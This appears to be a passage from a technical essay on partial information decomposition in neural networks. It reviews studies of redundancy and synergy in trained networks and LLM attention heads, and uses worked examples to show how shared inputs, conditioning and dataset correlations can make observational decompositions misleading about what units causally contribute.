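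Ehrlich and colleagues avoided sampling for most of their results by analysing every image in the training set and treating that set as the whole population. The results are exact for those images but may not hold for others.

### Changes during training

Tax and colleagues studied restricted Boltzmann machines, which have one visible layer and one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron is either on or off, with a probability that depends on the visible layer, so its values need no binning. They trained 100 of these networks, with 20 hidden neurons each, to classify images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The target was the correct digit, the sources were pairs of hidden neurons, and the redundancy measure was I_min.

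Early in training, redundancy was the largest part. Unique information later overtook it, and synergy grew throughout. The mutual information between hidden neurons rose and then fell back almost to zero, which suggests that the neurons first learned similar things and then specialised. Two other redundancy measures gave the same qualitative results.

Partway through training, about half of the neurons began to lose information about the digit, even though the network's error rate kept falling. Tax and colleagues had no firm explanation but suggested that these neurons might have come to rely more on synergy. The study did not intervene on any units, for example by ablating these neurons to test whether the network still needed them, so it shows only how the information about the digit was distributed.

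They also trained larger networks, with up to 500 hidden neurons. The error rate fell from about 20% to about 5%, while each neuron carried less information about the digit on average. As they examined larger groups of neurons (up to 12 at a time), the share of synergy peaked in larger networks, which an analysis of pairs alone would have missed.

Ehrlich and colleagues decomposed whole layers of five neurons, which have 7,579 parts. To summarize so many parts, they asked how many neurons someone would have to observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information. They called the answer representational complexity:

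C = Σ (size of part × smallest number of neurons that provide it) / total information

C is 1 if every piece of information is available from some single neuron, and it equals the number of neurons if all of the information requires the whole layer. With two neurons, C is 1 plus the share of the information that is synergistic.

The choice of measure affects C too. Ehrlich and colleagues used shared exclusions, which gives 0.415 bits of synergy for the exclusive-or of two bits, so C is 1.42. They report a C of 1.89 for two neurons with eight levels each, when the target is 1 if exactly one neuron is above a threshold. Both targets use exclusive-or logic, but the finer levels bring C closer to 2, so comparing networks with different numbers of levels could be misleading.

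In 20 networks trained on MNIST, C fell during training and was lower in later layers. Networks trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, showed a similar pattern after an initial plateau. C can fall even while synergy grows, as Tax and colleagues found it did, because they measured synergy in bits and C is an average. This can happen if the information available from single neurons grows faster than the synergy. Ehrlich and colleagues also argue that interactions among many neurons, which a study of pairs can't detect, matter most early in training.

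The fall in C during training is better supported than its fall from layer to layer. Ehrlich and colleagues compared C with a related information measure and with an estimate of the number of dimensions the activations occupy. Both were lower at the end of training than early on, but neither decreased consistently from one layer to the next.

Late in training, C was also higher on test images than on training images. The gap was especially wide in networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels. The weights were the same for both sets of images, so C depends on the dataset as well as the network. As in the work of Tax and colleagues, all of these results come from recorded activations, with no interventions on units.

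### Removing the most synergistic neurons

Proca and colleagues intervened on their copying and exclusive-or networks by removing neurons. They first calculated each neuron's average synergy with the other neurons in its layer, then set the neurons' outgoing activations to zero one after another. In some runs they started with the most synergistic neurons, and in others with the least synergistic.

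Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage, especially in the exclusive-or networks. Proca and colleagues give three possible reasons, which could all be true. Synergistic neurons may encode more information together, the task may require the kind of information they encode, and that information may be easier to disrupt because losing one neuron affects all its partners.

Part of the difference could also come from comparing active neurons with inactive ones. A neuron that is inactive on every input has zero synergy with every other neuron, so it ranks among the least synergistic, and removing it changes nothing. Removing neurons in order of how much their activations vary would show how much synergy adds to the prediction.

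These networks also had only four possible inputs, so a whole layer could carry at most 2 bits. The sources and the target both depended on the same two input bits.

Proca and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout was applied during training, not during the measurement, and it increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. With dropout, networks trained to copy kept working until they had lost more than half of their neurons, but networks trained on exclusive-or remained sensitive to losing synergistic neurons.

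Their other experiments varied the task. In one, simulated agents had to choose a direction based on the barriers around them, which represented the input bits of an exclusive-or. Synergy increased when the task went from two bits to three, even though the agents never fully mastered the three-bit version. It did not increase when the agents only had to walk further to the reward.

In another experiment, small recurrent networks learned pairs of decision-making tasks. Some pairs used the same set of inputs, and others required the network to attend to a different set for each task. When training alternated between the two tasks, synergy was higher for pairs that used different inputs. When the networks learned the tasks in these different-input pairs one after the other, they partly forgot the first task, and both accuracy and synergy were lower.

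Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports learning several tasks that combine different kinds of information. These later experiments show that synergy changes with the task, but they involved no ablation, so they don't show that the synergistic neurons caused the better performance.

### Attention heads during mathematical reasoning

More recent work applies the method to language models with billions of weights. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that combine information while a model solves a maths problem. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B-Base, but also tested other Qwen3 models, a Llama model and a Gemma model.

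They gave each model ten questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and recorded the magnitude of every head's output for each token the model generated. This discards the output's direction, so two quite different outputs with the same magnitude look identical.

For every pair of heads, Zhang and colleagues used the two heads' magnitudes at one token as the sources and their magnitudes at the next token as the target. They fitted a Gaussian distribution and measured redundancy with MMI. They gave each head a composition score, which measures synergy that remains synergy at the next token, and a preservation score, which measures redundancy that remains redundancy. They averaged each score over the head's pairings with all the other heads.

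Heads with more composition than preservation were concentrated in the middle layers, while heads with the opposite balance were more common in the outer layers. The exact location varied, and in the smallest Qwen3 model the composition heads appeared earlier. When Zhang and colleagues analysed only the multilayer perceptron, the other main component of each layer, composition grew stronger towards the later intermediate layers.

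Neither score uses the correct answer or the model's output, so the study needed other evidence to connect the middle layers with reasoning. One test used patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on patterns with one set of words to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the model's internal state, then tested it on patterns with the other set. It worked best in the middle layers. This shows that information about the rule can be decoded there, but not that the model uses it.

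The interventions come closer to showing what the network uses. When Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer or subtracted its contribution, later layers tended to change most if that layer was in the middle of the network. They also disabled more and more attention heads in Gemma3-12B-IT, by setting some of the heads' weights to zero, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell most when they disabled the composition heads first, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they disabled the preservation heads first.

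The ranking therefore predicts which heads matter for these problems. But the composition heads were mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly chosen heads came from every layer except the first and last. Removing composition heads might do more damage simply because the middle layers are important. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would test this.

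## Why can the decomposition mistake a shared input for a contribution?

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so its activations vary across a dataset only because the inputs vary. The input is therefore a common cause of every unit's activation and of the output, like the air pressure in the barometer example. Restricted Boltzmann machines are an exception because their neurons are random. Language models often pick each new token at random, but the tokens so far still determine every activation.

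Units also carry the effect of the input to the output, and some matter a great deal. But in most language models, each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers take as input, so information about the input can reach the output without passing through a given attention head. Recorded activations may look the same whether the signal passed through the head or around it.

### Four networks with the same decomposition

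Let the input be a fair bit, Z, and let two units copy it, so that A = B = Z. Here are four networks that differ only in how they compute the output:

- Y = A
- Y = B
- Y = A AND B
- Y = Z, through a connection that bypasses both units

In all four cases, A, B and Y are 0 for one input and 1 for the other. The cases therefore have the same probabilities and the same decomposition, which is 1 bit of redundancy and nothing else. I_min, MMI, Bertschinger's measure and shared exclusions all give this result, so a different redundancy measure wouldn't help.

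Now suppose that a researcher flips the value of one or both units after the input has set them. The networks respond differently:

| Output | Redundancy | Flip A only | Flip B only | Flip both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | output always changes | no effect | output always changes |
| B | 1 bit | no effect | output always changes | output always changes |
| A AND B | 1 bit | output changes if Z = 1 | output changes if Z = 1 | output always changes |
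| Z (bypass) | 1 bit | no effect | no effect | no effect |

A and B can have a bit of redundancy without being backups for each other, as in all four networks here. In the first three, flipping one unit alone can change the output, and in the fourth neither unit affects it. An output of A OR B would have the same decomposition, but there each unit would be a backup if the other got stuck at 0.

The recordings can't distinguish AND from OR because A and B never differ. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) makes the general point that observational data can't reveal how a mechanism responds to combinations that never occur, even if we know which variables influence which. For a neural network, a researcher can use the weights to calculate what would happen if A were 0 and B were 1, but that calculation is an intervention, and the decomposition doesn't include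 it.

Dividing redundancy into source and non-source parts doesn't help either, because Pica and colleagues' formula classifies the whole bit as source redundancy in all four networks, including the one with the AND gate.

*Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) uses "mechanism" for the way the parts of a system interact and "behaviour" for the statistical patterns that result. Partial information decomposition describes behaviour. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026), a review of research on interactions among three or more elements, states that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and that the same type of mechanism can produce different behaviours.

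A shared input can also hide an influence. If A and B are copies of Z and the output is A XOR B, the output is always 0, so there is no information to decompose. Yet flipping just one of them would change the output to 1 for every input. Janzing and colleagues use a similar XOR example to argue that a connection can be important even when the variable it leads to never changes.

### Synergy without interaction

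Two units that respond to the same input duplicate each other, so a common cause is expected to produce redundancy. It can also produce synergy when the units copy the input imperfectly, so synergy alone doesn't show that the units work together.

Let Z be a fair bit again, and let A and B each copy it with independent errors on 10% of inputs. In a deterministic network, these errors would have to come from other features of the input, such as a smudge on the part of an image that feeds into one unit. The output Y copies Z directly, so Y = Z and neither unit affects it.

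Someone who sees only A can guess the output correctly 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(Y|A) = 0.1 × log₂ (1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9) = 0.469 bits

I(A;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

The same is true of B. Now take someone who sees both units. They are both right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. When they agree, they are wrong with a probability of only 0.01/0.82 = 0.012, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, which happens on 18% of inputs, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the uncertainty is a full bit. Therefore:

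H(Y|A,B) = 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits

I(A,B;Y) = 1 − 0.258 = 0.742 bits

Under MMI, redundancy is 0.531 bits, neither unit has unique information, and synergy is 0.742 − 0.531 = 0.211 bits. I_min and Bertschinger's measure give the same result, because A and B have the same relationship with the output. Shared exclusions gives slightly more synergy, 0.269 bits. The three equations also have a solution with no synergy and 0.211 bits of unique information for each unit, but none of the four measures gives it.

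The synergy is real for an observer, who can tell when to trust A and B by looking at both together. But it has nothing to do with how the network computes Y, because the output would still be Z whatever values a researcher gave A and B.

The same thing happens with continuous activations. Suppose A, B and Y each consist of one shared Gaussian signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal. The correlation between any two of them is 0.5. A and B each provide 0.21 bits of information about Y, and together they provide 0.29 bits, so MMI gives 0.21 bits of redundancy and 0.08 bits of synergy. Zhang and colleagues also combined a Gaussian fit with MMI, so synergy between attention heads in their analysis could come from a shared signal and separate noise.

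This is consistent with a theorem by Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues, which Pérez-Reche reports. The theorem concerns variables that don't interact but all respond to the same Gaussian environment, each in a way that doesn't change over time. According to the theorem, such variables can show redundancy but not synergy, as measured by O-information, which for three variables equals R − S. In the Gaussian example, R is larger than S, as the theorem requires. Pérez-Reche concludes that observing synergy rules out this kind of shared drive, which is true of a net surplus of synergy but not of a positive S under MMI.

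Even a net surplus can arise without any influence if the units respond to different things. Suppose A is still the noisy copy of Z, but B records only whether A makes an error. B alone has no information about the output, A alone has 0.531 bits, and the two together determine it. If the parts are non-negative, the synergy must be 0.469 bits and the redundancy zero. Similarly, a microphone that picks up only background noise can help clean up a recording. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) describes the Gaussian version, in which two sources have synergy about a target even though one is uncorrelated with it.

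Even when units do influence one another, synergy doesn't require a mechanism that acts on three of them at once. Rosas and colleagues give an example with three magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, where forces act only between pairs. These forces favor opposite directions within each pair, but three spins can't all differ from one another. Suppose the three never all match and the other six patterns are equally likely. Any one spin then provides 0.08 bits of information about another, while two together provide 0.33 bits about the third, so MMI gives 0.25 bits of synergy.

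### Conditioning on the input

The usual way to correct for a known common cause is to hold it constant. Janzing and colleagues discuss a vaccine that older people request more often but that protects them less well. Age distorts any simple comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Comparing people of the same age avoids this distortion, as long as some of them choose the vaccine and others don't.

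A deterministic unit never makes a different choice. If X is the network's whole input, then X fixes the value of A, and nothing remains to be learned about A:

I(A;Y|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Y) = 0 − 0 = 0

Once we condition on the input, the mutual information between A and the output is zero, whether the output copies A or ignores it. The same holds for A and B together, so there is no information left to decompose.

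A standard formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from observations runs into the same difficulty. If X accounts for all the common causes of A and Y, then:

P(Y=y given do(A=a)) = Σ P(y|a,x) P(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) points out that it can be computed from observations alone only if all the relevant combinations occur. To find out what setting A to 0 does when Z is 1, we need observations with A = 0 and Z = 1, and there are none in the four networks above.

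The problem also arises when the copy is imperfect. Janzing and colleagues define the causal strength of a connection by comparing the real system with one where that connection is cut. They prove that conditional mutual information never exceeds this strength, and that it falls towards zero as A becomes a closer copy of the variable we condition on, however strongly A affects the output.

Conditioning instead on something coarser than the whole input, such as the correct label, lets activations still vary, but the features that the label leaves out remain as common causes. Suppose images of digits vary in the digit (D) and the stroke thickness (W), which are independent fair bits. Unit A records W, and a later unit Y also reads W directly from the image. Conditioning on D leaves 1 bit of mutual information between A and Y, although A has no influence on Y. Conditioning on W as well reduces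 it to zero. Both results would be the same if Y copied A instead of reading the image.

Conditioning can even make independent variables dependent. If A records D and Y records W, then A and Y are independent. But given whether D and W are equal, A determines Y, and the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. For this reason, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) warn against treating conditioning as subtraction in *Information Flows?*.

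Conditioning on the other units in the same layer is no safer. With continuous activations, one other neuron may identify the image, which again leaves no variation to compare. Binning the activations restores some variation, but it comes from image features that the bins don't capture, and those features may affect the output through other paths in the network.

Random noise can solve the problem if it enters the network itself. Suppose each unit in one layer adds independent noise to its activation and passes the result on. For a fixed input, any information A has about the output must then come from A's influence on it. But adding noise this way is an intervention, like assigning a drug by coin flip. If an analyst instead adds noise only to the recorded activations, to keep the mutual information finite, the noise never reaches the output and I(A;Y|X) is still zero.

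### When observation is enough

Observation and intervention agree if the sources are independent of each other and of every other cause of the target, and the target doesn't influence the sources. Observing A = a then gives no information about Y's other causes, so Y has the same probabilities as if someone had set A to a.

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) relies on this for logic gates with independent inputs. In an AND gate, for example, the output is 1 with probability 1/2 whether input A is observed to be 1 or forced to 1. The probabilities used in the gate's decomposition therefore describe the effects of changing its inputs as well as what an observer can predict. Janzing and colleagues likewise prove that, for two independent causes of a target, conditional mutual information equals their measure of causal strength.

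The sources must be independent of the output's other causes as well as of each other. Suppose the input consists of two independent fair bits, x₁ and x₂, and that A = x₁ and B = x₂. The network computes the output, x₁ XOR x₂, through connections that bypass both units. The decomposition gives 1 bit of synergy, exactly as it would if the network computed the output from A and B. It does so because A and B are perfect copies of the bits that determine the output, even though changing A or B has no effect on the output.

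Even when the sources are the only route to the output, the decomposition may not describe what changing them would do. In the small network from earlier, the output is the sum of two hidden neurons, A and B, which are never active together. Whenever A is 1 in the recordings, the output is 1. If someone forces A to 1, the output is still 1 for three of the four inputs, but for the fourth, B is also active and the output is 2, a value that never appears in the recordings. The 0.689 bits of synergy that MMI finds between the hidden neurons therefore describe only the combinations of A and B that occur in the recordings. When the two input bits are the sources, they are the only route to the output and all their combinations occur, so the 1 bit of synergy does describe what changing them would do.

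Units inside a network will rarely meet these conditions. Neurons in the same layer usually receive the same activations from the previous layer, and correlations between different input features add to the dependence. A researcher can check from recordings whether two units are independent of each other, but checking that they are independent of every other cause of the output requires knowing what those causes are.

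### Shared drives in time series

Recordings made over time might seem to prevent this mistake, because causes come before their effects. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, the target came one token after the sources.

A common measure for such data is transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer*. It is the information that the past of one process provides about the present of another, for someone who already knows the second one's past:

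transfer entropy from A to B = I(past of A; Bₜ | past of B)

Schreiber wanted to separate information that two systems exchange from information they share because of a common history or input. Conditioning on B's past helps account for the common history, but accounting for a common input requires conditioning on that input too.

Suppose that Z is a new coin toss at every step. A repeats each toss after one step and B repeats it after two:

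Aₜ = Zₜ₋₁

Bₜ = Zₜ₋₂

A and B are not connected, but B always shows what A showed one step earlier, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit from A to B and zero from B to A. Wibral and colleagues call this the common driver effect. Information seems to flow from the process that responds to the shared input sooner to the one that responds later. In a language model, this could happen if one head responded to a word immediately and another responded one token later.

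Decomposing the information doesn't remove the effect. If the sources are Aₜ₋₁ and Bₜ₋₁ and the target is Bₜ, A's previous value determines the target and B's previous value provides no information about it, so A has 1 bit of unique information. Together with the earlier examples, this shows that a shared input can produce a full bit of redundancy, synergy or unique information about a target that the units don't affect.

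Researchers who suspect a common driver can condition on it as well. In *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025), transfer entropy between two variables wrongly suggested a link, and conditioning on a third variable revealed that it was driving both. The method assumes that no common driver is missing from the data. *Common solar wind drivers behind magnetic storm-magnetospheric substorm dependency* (2018) gives an example where conditioning on only the driver or only the target's own past leaves a spurious relationship, so both are needed. For the coin tosses, conditioning on Zₜ₋₂ correctly reduces the transfer entropy from A to B to zero, but it would also be zero if A really did pass each toss on to B.

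Transfer entropy has other problems that a shared drive makes worse. Like any conditional mutual information, it includes synergy as well as unique information. In an example from James and colleagues, A is a series of coin tosses, and each new value of B is the exclusive-or of the previous values of A and B. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, although the past of A alone does not help predict the new value of B. Transfer entropy can also miss strong influences. Janzing and colleagues repeat an example from Ay and Polani in which two processes copy each other at every step. Each process then repeats its own value from two steps before, so its own past is enough to predict it and the transfer entropy is zero in both directions.

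Lizier and Prokopenko tested transfer entropy on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, where the causes are known exactly. Each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Transfer entropy still showed apparent transfer from cells two places away in a single step, which is too far for any influence to travel. This apparent transfer resembled the transfer from a real neighbour because the states of nearby cells are correlated. Where the cells ran through a regular cycle, transfer entropy from real neighbours almost vanished, even though changing a neighbour would have changed the cell.

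Lizier and Prokopenko obtained a much better match by conditioning only on the cell's direct causes. The result averaged 0.521 bits, compared with 0.523 bits for a measure of causal effect based on interventions. When they conditioned on 16 steps of the cell's history instead of one, the result fell to 0.193 bits. The good match depended on knowing which cells were the direct causes, and they warn that the method can still give badly wrong results if important combinations never occur in the data. For example, a short circuit may start a fire only near flammable material. If every such case in the data also has another source of fire, transfer entropy can't link the short circuit to the fire.

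Some researchers nevertheless use observational decompositions to measure causality. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, split the information that past observations provide about a future event into redundant, unique and synergistic "causalities". They argue that interventions are often expensive or impossible, and may push a system out of its natural state. Their method gave results consistent with the known dependencies in all 17 test cases, including one with a common cause. Each of the four methods they compared it with failed on several. Jansma objects that a measure of causality has to use interventions. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, add that methods that infer causality from improved prediction can't automatically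 exclude hidden common causes.

Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues include a term for unobserved variables, the causality leak, which is the uncertainty about the target that remains when all the recorded variables are known. A hidden driver that makes the target unpredictable would increase this term. But with the delayed coin tosses, a researcher who records only A and B can predict B perfectly, so the leak is zero and the method attributes the whole bit to A.

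## How does the dataset change the result for an unchanged network?

A network's decomposition depends on both its weights and the inputs a researcher runs through it, because both affect the probabilities. For example, Ehrlich and colleagues found that complexity differed between training and test images. The table shows how large the effect can be for four small networks, each with two binary units, A and B.

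| Output | Data | Redundancy | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A and B match 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| B | A and B independent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | A and B independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | same, without examples where both are 0 | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| A XOR B | A and B independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A XOR B | A and B match 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
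| A XOR B | A and B always match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | A and B independent | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A AND B | A and B match 90% of the time | 0.758 | 0 | 0 | 0.234 |

I_min, MMI and Bertschinger's measure all give these figures, which are in bits.

### A colour that usually matches the shape

Suppose a network receives equal numbers of circles and squares. Unit A records whether the shape is red or blue, and unit B records whether it is a circle or a square. The network computes its output Y from B alone, with Y = B. In the dataset, 90% of the circles are red and 90% of the squares are blue.

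B determines the output, so I(B;Y) = 1 bit. The colour matches the output 90% of the time, so I(A;Y) = 0.531 bits, the same as for each noisy copy earlier.

Once B is known, A adds nothing, so U_A + S = 0. If the parts are non-negative, both are zero. That leaves 0.531 bits of redundancy and 0.469 bits of unique information for B.

Now suppose the researcher recolours every image by coin toss. Colour no longer helps predict the output, so A's share falls to zero and B provides the whole bit as unique information. The weights have not changed, and the output does not depend on A in either dataset. The redundancy would be 0.189 bits with a match rate of 75%, and 1 bit with a perfect match, which would leave B with no unique information.

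The shared exclusions measure is also sensitive to the data. It gives 0.784 bits of redundancy for the original colours and 0.415 bits for the random ones. With the random colours, A has −0.415 bits of unique information, which cancels the redundancy.

### Leaving out examples

Two features that are independent in the world can be correlated in a dataset because of how someone chose the examples. Suppose A is whether a photo contains a dog, B is whether it contains a cat, and the two are independent fair bits. If the output Y equals A, then B provides no information about Y.

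Suppose that whoever collected the photos threw away those with neither animal. Three equally likely combinations remain. The output is 1 in two of them, so its entropy is 0.9183 bits. If there is no cat, there must be a dog. If there is a cat, which is true of two thirds of the photos, there is a dog in half of them and a full bit of uncertainty remains. Therefore:

H(Y|B) = 2/3 × 1 = 0.6667 bits

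I(B;Y) = 0.9183 − 0.6667 = 0.2516 bits

The cat unit now has 0.252 bits of redundancy with the dog unit about an output that the cat unit doesn't affect. The correlation between the two units comes entirely from removing photos, since the remaining photos are unchanged.

Choosing examples by the network's own answers can distort the result even more. Suppose unit A records the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, but the output depends on an unrelated feature and is right only half the time. Across all the questions, A has no information about the output. If a researcher keeps only the questions the network answers correctly, A always matches the output and has 1 bit of information about it.

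### Synergy that the dataset hides

The dataset can also hide a real interaction, such as the 1 bit of synergy that A XOR B has when A and B are independent fair bits.

If the features behind A and B agree on 90% of inputs, the output is 1 on only 10% of them, and its entropy is 0.469 bits. The output is just as likely to be 1 when A is 0 as when A is 1, and the same holds for B, so neither unit alone provides any information about the output and all 0.469 bits are synergy. If the features always agree, the output is always 0 and there is no information to decompose, as with the two copies of one bit earlier. The network computes its output from A and B the same way in all three datasets.

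Dividing synergy by the total information, as Proca and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal the loss, because synergy makes up 100% of the total whether the bits agree half the time or 90% of the time.

The result also depends on how often each feature occurs. Suppose A and B are independent, but B is 1 on only 10% of inputs. The output then equals A most of the time, so A has 0.531 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.469 bits. A researcher might conclude that the network relies mainly on A, although swapping A and B would not change the output.

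The AND gate in the table has more redundancy and less synergy when its inputs are correlated. When Pica and colleagues varied this correlation continuously, redundancy grew steadily as the inputs became more alike, and it changed from entirely non-source to entirely source redundancy. The gate stayed the same, so the split between source and non-source redundancy also depends on the data.

### Backgrounds, templates and rare classes

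Real datasets contain many correlations like the one between colour and shape. *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes one in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, where most of the men are not blond and many of the women are. In Waterbirds, a standard test set for image classifiers, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A unit that responds to water can therefore carry information about a network's answer even if the network uses only the bird to produce it.

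Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the label without being causally related to it, and core if it is what the task is about. They can't tell the two apart by how much information each carries about the label. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features in several datasets by their mutual information with the label, and some of the highest-ranked groups were mainly spurious. Removing all the core features left the classes almost as easy to separate as removing all the spurious ones did.

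Studies of language models often use prompts written to a template, which can make two features perfectly correlated. In prompts such as "Anna is taller than Ben. Who is taller?", the answer is always the first name. A head that tracks the first name and a head that tracks the taller person would be indistinguishable, and all their information would be redundant. Adding prompts such as "Anna is shorter than Ben. Who is taller?" would distinguish them. The template also keeps some words constant. If a head responds only to the word "taller", its output is the same for all the original prompts, so it carries no information about anything, even if the model couldn't answer without that head.

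Class imbalance limits the total information available to decompose. If a network with two possible outputs gives one of them on 1% of inputs, the output's entropy is only 0.081 bits, and non-negative parts can't add up to more than that. A group of units that detects a rare disease would therefore appear to carry very little information on a dataset of mostly healthy patients.

### Decomposing the dataset itself

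Researchers can find out how much of a result could come from the data by decomposing the dataset without a network, using parts of the input as sources and the correct label as the target. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2023) does this with Bertschinger's measure for datasets that combine different kinds of input, such as images and text.

Two of the datasets, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, consist of questions about images. VQA 2.0 pairs the same question with different images that require different answers, so nobody can answer reliably from the question alone. Synergy made up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0 and 83% in CLEVR, which its designers balanced more strictly. Most of this synergy was therefore present before anyone trained a model. Anyone who finds synergy between image units and text units on either dataset would need to show that it doesn't just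 reflect the design of the questions.

Liang and colleagues also decomposed each model's behaviour by replacing the correct labels with the model's predictions. The parts were consistently larger than those computed with the correct labels. One likely reason is that a prediction depends only on the inputs, whereas real labels are noisy.

They then tested the models with one input missing. Models lost more accuracy when the missing input had more unique information about their predictions (correlation of 0.8). Where unique information was close to zero, the loss correlated with synergy at 0.73 and with redundancy at only 0.01. This is good evidence that the parts can be used to predict which inputs a model needs. But the sources were the model's inputs, which are the only route to the output, unlike most units inside a network.

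The estimates were less reliable on harder data. In one artificial dataset, the label depended only on information common to both inputs, and the true redundancy was 0.58 bits. One of the two estimators gave only 0.16 bits of redundancy, and it gave 0.05 bits of synergy when there was none. All of these figures are averages over a dataset, so they can't show whether a part comes from every example or from a small group. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) proposes estimating the parts for individual examples.

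*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024), from Sanghamitra Dutta's research group, uses the same approach to measure how spurious a dataset is. The sources are the foreground and background of each image. For the Waterbirds dataset, the researchers cut each bird out of its background, used a neural network to sort the birds and the backgrounds into clusters, and counted how often each combination of clusters occurred with each label. They measured spuriousness as the unique information in the background.

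The background had 0.167 bits of unique information in the original dataset and 0.0001 bits after the researchers made the four combinations of bird and background equally common. They also fine-tuned an image classifier on each version, and accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 29.75% to 86.60%. The two classifiers had different weights, so the comparison shows what networks learn from each dataset rather than how the decomposition of a single network would change.

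The sizes of the parts are harder to trust. On the balanced data they added up to 0.035 bits. A classifier that is right at least 86.6% of the time in every group must have at least 0.43 bits of information about the label, so the clusters had lost most of the label information in the images. In a second dataset, which pairs handwritten digits with vehicles, the background digit still had 0.246 bits of unique information after balancing. Which digit appears can't help predict the vehicle once all the combinations are equally common, so the remaining information must come from some other difference between the digit images or from estimation error.

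The researchers acknowledge that someone has to identify the core and spurious features first, and that a small change in the dataset can greatly affect the values. In the published version, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to six datasets, compared several candidate measures of spuriousness on small examples, and chose a new one. They report that it agrees with worst-group accuracy.

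### Two features that always match

If every circle is red and every square is blue, colour and shape provide the same information. *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) discusses a dilemma that earlier researchers had noticed in such cases. Someone selecting features for a model should keep only one of the two, because the second adds no information, but someone explaining the data should give them equal credit, because they are equally informative.

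Their answer is to report three numbers for each feature F instead of one:

- its mutual information with the target
- its feature-wise synergy, which is the most extra information it can provide by combining with any group of the other features
- its feature-wise redundancy, which is how much of the first two amounts the other features make unnecessary

The three numbers satisfy:

I(F;Y) + synergy − redundancy = I(F;Y|all other features)

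When colour and shape match, each feature has 1 bit of mutual information, no synergy and 1 bit of redundancy. Each feature is informative, but its net amount is zero, so either one can be dropped without losing information. A feature that no other feature duplicates would also have 1 bit of mutual information, but no redundancy.

Searching over groups of features helps when a duplicate hides an interaction. Suppose Y = F₁ XOR F₂, and F₃ is a copy of F₁. Adding F₁ to F₂ and F₃ adds no information about Y, because F₃ already carries the same information as F₁. Westphal and colleagues would still give F₁ 1 bit of synergy, from its combination with F₂ alone, and 1 bit of redundancy.

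Searching every group takes too long for large datasets, so their algorithm assumes that features never combine synergistically to provide redundant information about another feature. This assumption fails for three bits in which the third is the exclusive-or of the first two.

One example of the method uses house prices in Northern California. Longitude and latitude mean little separately but give an exact location together. Longitude is also partly redundant with distance from the coast, but this depends on the direction of the coastline. If the coast ran from east to west, latitude would be partly redundant with that distance instead.

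A researcher cannot determine which feature a network uses by selecting one feature or by sharing the credit between features. When colour and shape always match, a selection method could keep the colour and discard the shape without losing any information, even though the output depends only on the shape.

### Using a feature and representing it

The network that reads shape (Y = B) and the one that reads colour (Y = A) contain the same two units, so both represent the colour, but only the second uses it. In this example, the task is to identify the shape, and the colour matches it 90% of the time. If the target is the correct label, both networks have the same decomposition, with 0.531 bits of redundancy and 0.469 bits of unique information for B.

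With the output as the target, the second network instead has 0.469 bits of unique information for A. Without the images that break the pattern, the two networks would have the same decomposition for either target.

Retraining only the last layer of a classifier can make it much more accurate on the groups that break a spurious correlation. The units before that layer don't change, so decomposing their information about the correct label would give the same result before and after retraining.

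Researchers usually test whether a network uses a spurious correlation by measuring its accuracy on examples where the correlation fails. High accuracy on other examples is misleading, as *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) explains, because a model can achieve it by learning the spurious feature. The classifier trained on the original Waterbirds got 29.75% accuracy in its worst group, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which strongly suggests that it relied on the background.

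The strength of a correlation does not reliably indicate whether a network uses it. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a few examples can be enough to make a model rely mainly on a spurious feature if that feature is simple and the core feature is complex. A decomposition of the dataset might therefore find little spurious information even when the trained network depends on the spurious feature.

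A more direct test is to change an image's colour but not its shape and see whether the output changes. If it does, the network uses colour, though possibly through a path that doesn't include unit A.

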